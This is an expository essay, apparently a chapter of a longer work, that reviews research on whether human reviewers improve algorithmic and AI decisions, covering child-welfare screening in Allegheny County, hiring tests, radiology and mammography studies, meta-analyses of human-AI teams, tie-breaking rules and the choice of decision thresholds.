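A wrong input or a software fault is often the easiest mistake to catch. If a clerk enters another man's convictions for the Kentucky defendant, his score will be too high, and a judge who reads the file can see why. In an unusual case, the inputs are correct but leave out something decisive, like Meehl's broken leg. The reviewer then has to learn the missing fact and correctly judge how much it matters.

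The world can also change after developers train a model. Suppose the court starts texting defendants the day before each hearing, and half as many of them miss court. Every score is now too high, but no single file looks wrong. A judge who rarely hears what happened to the people she released may never notice, but an analyst who compares predicted and actual rates every month soon would. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that used three difficult tasks with examples unlike those in the AI's training data. People working with the AI did no better than the AI alone, even though it most needed help under these conditions.

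### Trusting too much and too little

A reviewer over-relies on an algorithm when she accepts its wrong answers, and under-relies on it when she rejects its right ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) links over-reliance to automation bias, the tendency to follow an algorithm despite available information that contradicts it. A reviewer may miss a dangerous case because the system didn't flag it, or act on a wrong flag. The paper links under-reliance to algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

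Most studies of automation bias look at cockpits and medical diagnosis, where someone could in principle find the right answer, while most studies of algorithm aversion look at predictions about the future. Even the best forecaster is often wrong, so a judge who stops trusting a risk score because one low-risk defendant missed court is overreacting.

Suppose an algorithm answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and a reviewer checks each answer:

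| | She accepts it | She overrides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm right | 72 | 8 |
| Algorithm wrong | 8 | 12 |

The algorithm alone gets 80 answers right. With the reviewer, 84 final answers are right, because she keeps 72 of the algorithm's right answers and corrects 12 of its wrong ones. She still over-relies on it in 8 cases, by accepting a wrong answer, and under-relies on it in another 8, by rejecting a right one. A colleague who also overrides 20 answers, but picks them at random, would typically reject 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, leaving 68 right. Both reviewers override the algorithm equally often, so the number of overrides doesn't show whether a reviewer improves accuracy.

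The better reviewer rejects 60 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones. If she keeps doing so after an upgrade makes the algorithm 95 percent accurate, she will correct 3 answers and spoil 9 or 10 out of every 100. She can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but there are far fewer wrong ones to find. At these rejection rates, she improves accuracy only if the algorithm is right less than about 86 percent of the time.

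### A software fault in Allegheny County

De-Arteaga and colleagues could study real mistakes because of a fault in a child-protection system. When someone phones the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report that a child may be in danger, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped the workers by producing a score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with child welfare, the courts and other services. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is in the top bands, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

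For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete histories. Most were still close to the correct values. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores the workers had seen.

The workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60 percent of the cases that should have scored higher, and in around 30 percent of the others. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families in the same score range, which supports the workers' choices.

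Workers were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all families labeled mandatory and 57 percent of those given that label by mistake. Some of the mislabeled families may have needed investigating anyway, since a score just below the cutoff is still high. At lower scores, an overestimate made little difference to what workers did.

The workers did pay some attention to the tool. They investigated 58 percent of the families it would have labeled mandatory before it was introduced, and 71 percent afterwards. But they had also heard the phone call, and they could look up the family's records in the county's system, which still showed the missing history. They had also learned the job without a score, and workers who start with one might not get into the habit of reading the records.

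The fault was therefore about as easy to catch as an algorithm's mistakes get. The workers corrected individual cases but apparently didn't identify the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found it if the screen had shown a summary of the tool's inputs, but that they might also have trusted the summary and stopped checking the records.

A later study of the same county looked at race. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of letting the tool decide alone:

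| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers kept the gap much smaller than the tool would have made it, mostly by continuing to make decisions as they had before. It is less clear whether they were correcting the tool's mistakes. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers using it. After the county supplied better data, the tool alone was 2 points less accurate than the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

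They also argue that the workers weren't trying to predict what the tool predicts. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the research group's own account, describes a worker who checked criminal records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant. The tool's inputs include criminal history. The worker may have been using good sense or ignoring useful information, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures because they are too unstable.

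A randomized trial in another American county gives better evidence that such tools can help people without replacing them. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, let teams of about five social workers consult a similar score for a randomly chosen part of a sample of 4,681 children. Children in that group had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families and did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Notes from their meetings suggest that because the score summarized the family's past, the teams had more time to discuss things it didn't cover, such as recent changes at home. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases.

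The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. It therefore can't show directly whether people added anything to the tool. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams probably did better than the tool would have alone, but this estimate depends on modeling and is less certain than the result about injuries.

### Managers and monitors who made things worse

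Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015; journal version 2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25 percent longer. Longer stays mattered because the firms paid for weeks of training, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

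The researchers measured how often each manager went against the test. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant was hired ahead of two green ones, which counts as two exceptions. The maximum would be six, if the manager hired both yellow applicants, so the manager's exception rate is 2/6, or 33 percent. The average in the study was 22 percent. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher than their colleagues' hired people who stayed in the job for 6 or 7 percent less time.

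A manager might make more exceptions because the green applicants that month are weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but who were hired there in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow applicant stayed about 4 percent longer than that applicant, though this estimate is imprecise. Greens and yellows passed over for a red one stayed 12 to 14 percent longer. Among all hires who had left, greens had stayed 11 percent longer than yellows. That gap is larger than 4 percent, so the managers may have known something about the yellow applicants they picked, but not enough to justify picking them. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions were not noticeably more productive either.

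The firms' records don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant turned the job down. The managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, which gave them little chance to learn from their mistakes.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested people with no inside knowledge. The 292 participants, over half of them students at a Zurich university, predicted how American high-schoolers had ranked on a math test. They saw nine facts about each one, such as favorite subject and family background, and a suggested answer from either a statistical model or an equally accurate person. Some participants had to submit the suggestion unchanged, while others could adjust it.

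Left unchanged, the algorithm's suggestions were off by an average of 17.4 percentile points. When people could adjust them, the average error rose to 18.0 points. Participants changed 64 percent of the suggestions with smaller errors but only 60 percent of those with the largest errors, and they made smaller changes to the suggestions with the largest errors.

The participants had almost no way to recognize a large error, because they saw the same nine facts as the model. A student who did brilliantly despite an unpromising profile looked just like the others with that profile. The experiment mainly shows that people change a model's predictions even when they have no good basis for doing so. The same may happen in any office where the reviewer sees only the form that the algorithm has already processed.

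Permission to adjust the model's suggestions did raise the share of choices in which participants preferred the model to the other person, from 66 to 73 percent. An employer might accept slightly larger errors if staff would otherwise refuse to use a good algorithm. However, participants who could adjust the suggestions were also more confident in their final answers, even though those answers were slightly worse.

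People can also resist an algorithm's influence without catching any mistakes. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, worked with a selective American university where admissions officers saw a score beside each application. The score for each of 19,545 applications came from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70 percent of the applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet getting the more favorable score hardly changed an applicant's chance of admission. If the officers avoided passing on these arbitrary differences by giving the score little weight, they may also have missed useful information in it.

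### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Radiologists have much more expertise than these students, and often have information that the AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (such as vital signs and lab results), both, or neither. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

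The AI, which used only the image, had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. The AUC rose to 0.88 when a formula combined the AI's prediction with a judgment that a radiologist had made without seeing it.

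Gains and losses canceled out in the average. The AI's prediction helped when it was confident that a patient did not have a condition, and did harm when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had confidently ruled out a condition.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own information, and they treated the two as independent even though both came partly from the same image. Only the second error can make the result worse than it would be without the AI.

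Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 30 percent. The radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 30 percent. The AI detects the same shadow and also estimates 30 percent. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent confirmation, she counts the shadow twice. Her odds rise from 3:7 to 81:49, a probability of 62 percent, and she may order a test the patient doesn't need.

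To avoid such errors, Agarwal and colleagues suggest using the AI's prediction to decide whether the AI, a radiologist or both should read the X-ray. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who didn't see the AI's answer. A radiologist with the AI's help was rarely best, though that would change if radiologists learned to combine the information correctly. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019, so a hospital with a newer one would have to work out again which X-rays to assign to the AI and which to radiologists.

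### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in performance by its standard deviation. They then compared the combination with whichever of the two had been better alone:

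| | Combination compared with the better of the two |
| --- | --- |
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person typically made the result worse.

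In one set of experiments, people working with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who have trouble recognizing fake reviews have little basis for rejecting the AI's answer.

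In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. So the results are evidence against letting people combine the AI's answer with their own in their heads. They don't contradict the gains from combining separate human and AI judgments with a formula. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

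Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice.

When participants were given explanations and told the right answers, people and algorithms together did better than either alone by about 0.3 standard deviations, though with wide uncertainty. When they were given explanations but not told the right answers, the combination did worse than the better of the two by about the same amount. An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing until people have seen such explanations fail. But no experiment in the collection randomly varied whether participants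 were told the right answers, so other differences between the studies could explain this result.

### Newer models

The average loss may already be out of date. *Confirmation bias* notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) presents an automated meta-analysis that adds new studies as they appear, and reports mixed evidence on whether working with AI improves results.

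Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that a doctor's supervision could make medical AI less accurate, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians. In one study they cite, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it scored 76 percent. In another, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of those cases.

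The GPT-4 result is direct evidence that physicians failed to use good advice. The o3 result compares the AI with doctors working alone, so it measures the AI's lead but not what happens when a doctor checks its answers. If the pattern in Vaccaro's experiments holds, a doctor's corrections are unlikely to help on average when the AI is this far ahead.

This evidence calls for caution, however, because nearly all of it comes from written cases and simulated patients. Someone has already chosen the relevant facts and written them down, which is part of a doctor's work on a real ward. Two of the four authors also have commercial interests in medical AI that works without doctors. On the other hand, newer models have since replaced the ones they discuss, and many studies didn't adapt the AI to the medical task, so the figures may understate what AI can do now.

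Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they think doctors and AI work best together because AI alone hasn't reliably done better than doctors. Agarwal's experiment only partly supports this. The radiologists' judgments contained useful information, but showing the radiologists the AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average.

As models improve, reviewers have to be much more selective about which answers they reject. Suppose an AI is right 99 percent of the time, and a doctor still recognizes 60 percent of its wrong answers. She will make the final answers more accurate only if she rejects fewer than one in 165 of the right ones. A doctor who rejects more than that could still be worth having if the mistakes she catches, such as a dose ten times too high, are much more dangerous than those she introduces.

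## Does it help to have people judge before they see the algorithm's answer?

On average, the radiologists in Agarwal's study did no better when they saw the AI's predictions, but the judgments they made without seeing those predictions improved a forecast that combined both. So it seems to matter when people see the algorithm's answer and who combines it with their judgment.

Suppose a radiologist checks an X-ray for a broken rib and types "no fracture" before the software reports a fracture. She can't have copied the software's mistakes, though both could still miss the same hairline crack. The hospital can also see that they disagree and ask someone else to look. If she had seen the software's answer first and gone along with it, nobody would know that she might have disagreed. The hospital can later use its record of her answers to check how often she is right when the two disagree, and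 decide how much weight to give her judgment.

In some human-first workflows, the person then sees the software's answer and can change her own, so only her first answer is independent. In others, she answers only once, and a fixed rule combines her answer with the software's.

### Letting people revise

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with the X-ray. The other eight had to record their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's answers and could then revise them.

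Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 71 percent of the findings it flagged, compared with 65 percent for those who judged first. Some of this extra agreement was mistaken. On the findings that experts are least likely to dispute, the radiologists who saw the answers from the start were right more often when the AI was right (96 percent, compared with 94) but less often when it was wrong (62 percent, compared with 66).

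Across all findings, the two groups were right 91 and 90 percent of the time, and the AI was right 94 percent of the time. Only 7 percent of the findings were present, so someone who reported nothing would have been right 93 percent of the time. With so few radiologists, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups.

The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, including about 5 percent of those that the AI contradicted. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Their diagnoses stayed independent, but they made little use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

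Lay people in another experiment had the opposite problem of following an algorithm when it was wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. The witness statements in each case pointed clearly one way. A fictitious AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. In the third case, 66 percent of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37 percent of those who judged afterwards.

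But the people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, and only 43 percent gave the right answer. In the other group, 34 percent answered correctly with the AI's assessment in front of them, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the wrong assessment. Another 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, which also counted as wrong.

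A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. In the three cases where the AI was wrong, the judgments people made before seeing its assessment were closer to the evidence. After seeing it, 31 percent of these people got all three cases right, compared with 30 percent of the other group.

These cases were designed to be easy, but a real AI may make most of its mistakes on cases that people also find hard. Still, the experiments show that people can give up a good judgment soon after making it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that someone else should settle disagreements between the person and the AI.

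Other experiments have found little benefit from letting people judge first and then revise. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen that found a marginal gain in accuracy, and an earlier one of their own that found none. In Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi's *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), lay people predicted whether defendants would commit another crime, saw a prediction from a program they knew was right 68 percent of the time, and then predicted again. The program had only a small effect. Paying participants for correct predictions didn't make them more responsive to it, but paying them to follow its advice did.

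The first judgments can still be useful if the organization keeps them. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, considers a group of forecasters who each make a forecast, see the AI's, and revise their own. The average of the revised forecasts may give too much weight to the AI's forecast, or too little if the forecasters distrust it.

Suppose a group's average forecast was 40 at first and 50 after its members saw the AI's forecast. A formula can move the final forecast to 47 if the group gave the AI too much weight, or to 54 if it gave too little. In three laboratory experiments, this procedure was at least as accurate as the original average, the revised average and the AI alone.

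### Letting a second person break ties

A simpler rule for yes-or-no decisions doesn't require past data. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call it the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without the AI's help and breaks the tie.

Let h be the chance that a person is right and a the chance that the AI is right, and suppose that all three make mistakes independently. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is and the second person agrees with that one:

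accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h.

If the AI is right 85 percent of the time and people 75 percent, the three terms are 0.64, 0.08 and 0.16, so the final answer is right about 88 percent of the time. If people are right only 65 percent of the time, the final answer is right about 81 percent of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

This happens because the final answer differs from the AI's only when both people disagree with the AI. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 150 mistakes. Two people who are each right 75 percent of the time will correct 84 of these mistakes and spoil 53 of the AI's 850 right answers. Two people who are right 65 percent of the time will correct 63 and spoil 104. In general, breaking ties this way beats the AI only if

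a / (1 − a) < (h / (1 − h))².

People have to be right more than about 70 percent of the time if the AI is right 85 percent of the time, and about 91 percent if it is right 99 percent.

Berger and colleagues give a similar formula for the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises one person who decides. In their data, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. With these rates, the formulas give:

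| Who decides | People right 75% of the time | People right 65% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person alone | 75% | 65% |
| One person with the AI's advice | 80% | 73% |
| AI alone | 85% | 85% |
| One person and the AI, with a second person to break ties | 88% | 81% |

The 88 percent figure depends heavily on the two people making different mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is above about 0.24, the advantage over the AI disappears, even if neither person's errors are related to the AI's.

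This may be why the method did worse than the AI alone in all six datasets in the team's companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). These included skin cancer images, forecasting questions, and the defendants from Dressel and Farid's COMPAS experiment. In five of the six, people's answers were more closely related to each other than to the AI's. Still, the method was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. An organization that now relies on panels of people could benefit from it, even if the AI would do better alone.

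### Ten datasets

To compare tie-breaking with AI advice, Berger and colleagues used 10 datasets from earlier experiments, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. The team simulated tie-breaking using answers that people had given without AI. They formed every possible pair of people for each case and calculated what the rule would have decided. Then they compared the results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice.

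Tie-breaking was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95 percent interval from 3.7 to 5.3. The smallest gain was in judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, where the true gain could easily be zero.

The difference comes from the third or so of cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
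| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Final answer right when one person has the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Final answer right when a second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% |

People who see the AI's advice tend to stick to their own answer, which works well only when the AI is wrong. A second person brought in to break the tie has no earlier answer to defend. But when the AI was wrong, that second person was right less than half the time, probably because many of these cases are hard for people too. Across all the cases the AI got wrong, tie-breaking was 12 points less accurate than AI advice. Tie-breaking was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. A hospital that mainly wants protection from the AI's mistakes might therefore do better by showing doctors the AI's advice than by using a tie-breaker.

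Tie-breaking compares less favorably with the AI alone than with AI advice. In 1,000 cases with these average rates, the second person would break about 149 + 61 = 210 ties correctly, the same number as always siding with the AI. Much of the gain over AI advice may come from giving an accurate AI more influence, rather than from using people's knowledge better. But results varied by task. Where people with advice already did better than the AI, Berger and colleagues found that tie-breaking did better still.

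The method's accuracy also depends on who breaks ties. The team divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. With someone from the best third breaking ties, the method was 6 to 17 points more accurate than AI advice, depending on how accurate the first person was. With someone from the worst third, it was 1 to 3 points less accurate. A hospital could let junior doctors judge every case and send only the disagreements to a senior colleague.

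### Reviewing online content

Three of the datasets resemble the work of people who review online content:

| Task | AI accuracy | Gain over AI advice | Cases that needed a tie-breaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.6 points | 49% |
| Detecting deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 points | 42% |
| Judging whether headlines are true | 52% | 3.0 points (could be zero) | 48% |

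The hotel reviews show how misleading the gain over advice can be. People on their own were right 51 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. With an AI that is right 87 percent of the time, the formula predicts about 69 percent accuracy for tie-breaking, so a website would do much better to let the AI decide. Even participants who saw the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy did 6 points better than tie-breaking.

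The AI that judged the headlines was GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. It rated 65 percent of the true headlines "unsure," and the researchers counted those ratings as wrong. A current model would probably do much better.

The participants in all three experiments were also people recruited online, not trained moderators who know a platform's rules. A platform that reviews millions of posts might be unable to afford a second opinion on almost half of them.

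### One radiologist and one AI

In many countries, two radiologists independently read each mammogram taken for breast screening. If they disagree, a further review called arbitration decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. According to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, using two readers with arbitration finds 6 to 15 percent more cancers. But radiologists are scarce, so several hospitals have tried replacing one of the two with AI.

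Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, tested this on 55,581 women in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three saw something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the images, this time with the AI's marks in front of them, and decided whether to recall the woman. Since every mammogram had all three readings, the researchers could work out how many cancers each combination would have found:

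| Initial readers | Cancers found |
| --- | --- |
| AI | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

Adding one radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers, or one for every 3,700 women screened. Adding a second found another 8, or one for every 6,900. So the radiologists found cancers that the AI missed, even though it was about as good as two of them. The result for the AI "alone" also depended on radiologists, because they decided whom to recall. The figures leave out any cancers that the AI and both radiologists missed, because women whom all three cleared had no further tests.

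AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reports that the Karolinska Institute replaced one radiologist with the same AI system in 2023. Since then, the readers have flagged more mammograms, but fewer women have been called back for tests and the share of women found to have cancer has risen. These results compare the periods before and after the switch, so other changes could have contributed.

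British results show how much depends on the people who settle disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centers. The researchers replaced the second reader with Google's AI and had 22 professionals arbitrate the cases that needed it. They also knew which women had developed cancer by the next screening round, about three years later.

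Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together flagged about a third of the cancers that doctors had originally found only after the screening, more than twice the share that two human readers flagged. After arbitration, the share fell to 8 or 9 percent, compared with about 6 percent for two human readers. The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, including 80 whose cancers doctors had originally found only after the screening.

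Not all of these were the arbiters' mistakes. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of these women. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them, but in 24 it had marked the cancer and nothing else. The arbiters also prevented almost 3,900 unnecessary recalls of healthy women, which would have gone ahead if the program had trusted every flag.

In the end, the AI and one reader found about as many cancers as two readers did. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which using the same AI as second reader increased cancer detection by 17.7 percent. Warren's more modest result suggests that programs may lose much of such a gain if arbiters don't know when to trust the AI.

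In the latest randomized evidence, from the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists didn't judge independently of the AI, which decided whether one or two of them would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report results for 105,934 women. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for ordinary double reading, with no more false alarms. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading, but this difference could be due to chance.

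Radiologists can therefore do well when they see the AI's marks, at least if the AI also sends the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists. The trial didn't test having radiologists read first without AI and then using a rule to combine their answers with the AI's, so it doesn't show which arrangement is better.

### Keeping skills, and paying for them

People who always see the AI's answer may gradually become less able to work without it. In colonoscopy, a doctor who gets used to software that points out growths might search less carefully when it is switched off. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that examined this risk among doctors at several centers. The study was observational, so it can't rule out that something else changed when the doctors started using AI. Berger's team also cites research in which students relied too heavily on AI and learned less,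 and a study in which results were better when people first tried to find a solution themselves.

That is a reason to have doctors judge first, but it isn't direct evidence that doing so preserves their skills. The tie-breaking data can't test this either, because they don't follow people over years. Recording first judgments would at least let a hospital check each year whether its doctors were getting worse without AI, whereas with only joint decisions on record it might not find out until the software failed.

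Judging first doesn't necessarily take longer. In Fogliato's experiment, both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. The main burden is needing a second person to break ties, which was necessary in 20 to 49 percent of cases in Berger's datasets (the lower figure is 22 in one passage of the paper). That is a lot of extra work for a clinic where one doctor now decides with AI advice.

A screening program that already uses two readers can instead save work by replacing one of them with AI. In the London study, this halved the number of initial readings but raised arbitrations by 53 percent. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40 percent if an arbitration takes five times as long as an initial reading.

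The savings are larger if no human reads the mammograms. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* estimates that replacing both human readers with AI would be the most cost-effective choice for British breast screening and save about £26 million a year. The program's budget is about £199 million. Adding AI to two human readers would bring the largest health benefit, but not enough to justify the cost.

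But these estimates depend on how well the AI works in routine use. When British researchers ran Google's system at 12 screening sites, without letting it affect patients' care, its scores had shifted enough that they had to adjust the cutoff for recalling women. A screening program that keeps one independent human reader might notice such a shift because the reader and the AI would suddenly disagree more often.

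## If the algorithm predicts, what is left for a person to decide?

If a breast-screening program lowers its AI system's cutoff, it will find more cancers but also recall more healthy women. Even if the AI estimated every woman's risk perfectly, someone would still have to choose the cutoff.

### From a risk to an action

Suppose a judge must either release a defendant or jail him until trial, and p is the chance that he will miss court if she releases him. Jailing a man who would have come back is a false alarm, with a cost of F. Releasing a man who then misses court is a miss, with a cost of M. On average, jailing him costs (1 − p) × F and releasing him costs p × M. Jail is therefore the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

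p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the predicted probability above which one action becomes better than the other. Take 100 defendants who each have a 30 percent risk, and two courts that disagree about the costs:

| Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Threshold | Cost of jailing all 100 | Cost of releasing all 100 | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
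| 1 to 4 | 20% | 70 × 1 = 70 | 30 × 4 = 120 | Jail |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 70 × 4 = 280 | 30 × 1 = 30 | Release |

Both courts use the same forecast correctly. It describes how often such defendants miss court, but it doesn't measure the harm of a missed hearing or of weeks spent in a cell for no reason. The two courts would agree only if an algorithm could identify in advance the 30 people who will miss court, and no algorithm can.

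The calculation also works backwards. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never made that comparison.

Comparing cutoffs by the fraction of cases they classify correctly treats both kinds of error as equally bad. For the emergency-room patients with bleeding, a cutoff at 7 on the Glasgow-Blatchford Score classified more people correctly than a cutoff at 1. But out of every 100 patients, doctors using the lower cutoff would admit about 10 more who go on to have a bad outcome and 30 more who don't. The lower cutoff is better if sending home one of those 10 is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission, and most doctors would probably say it is.

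Researchers can leave the choice of threshold to the people who have to make it. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* considers which heart patients might skip a CT scan and go straight to an invasive examination of their arteries. It gives the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds including 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 percent. A doctor who picks 5 percent accepts up to 19 unnecessary examinations to avoid one miss, compared with up to two or three at 30 percent.

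### Police bullets in Denver

In 1974, Denver's police chief wanted to replace the department's round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, because people hit by the old bullets could too often shoot back. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that hollow-point bullets caused far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts, and everyone argued about which bullet was best. Dawes recounts in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that the policymakers and the ballistics experts ended up doing each other's jobs, and doing them poorly.

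The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who published their account in 1976, split the question in two. They first asked the policymakers what mattered in a bullet. The policymakers named the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these measures, without being asked which one they preferred. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each measure should count, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting them equally and combined those weights with the experts' ratings.

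The ratings settled a good part of the dispute. Stopping power depended mostly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and harm to bystanders depended mostly on how deep the bullet went. A bullet could therefore stop people better without being more dangerous, though the two sides had argued as if it couldn't. The bullet with the best total stopped people better than the old one and was less likely to injure them than either the old one or the one the chief had recommended. The city council accepted it.

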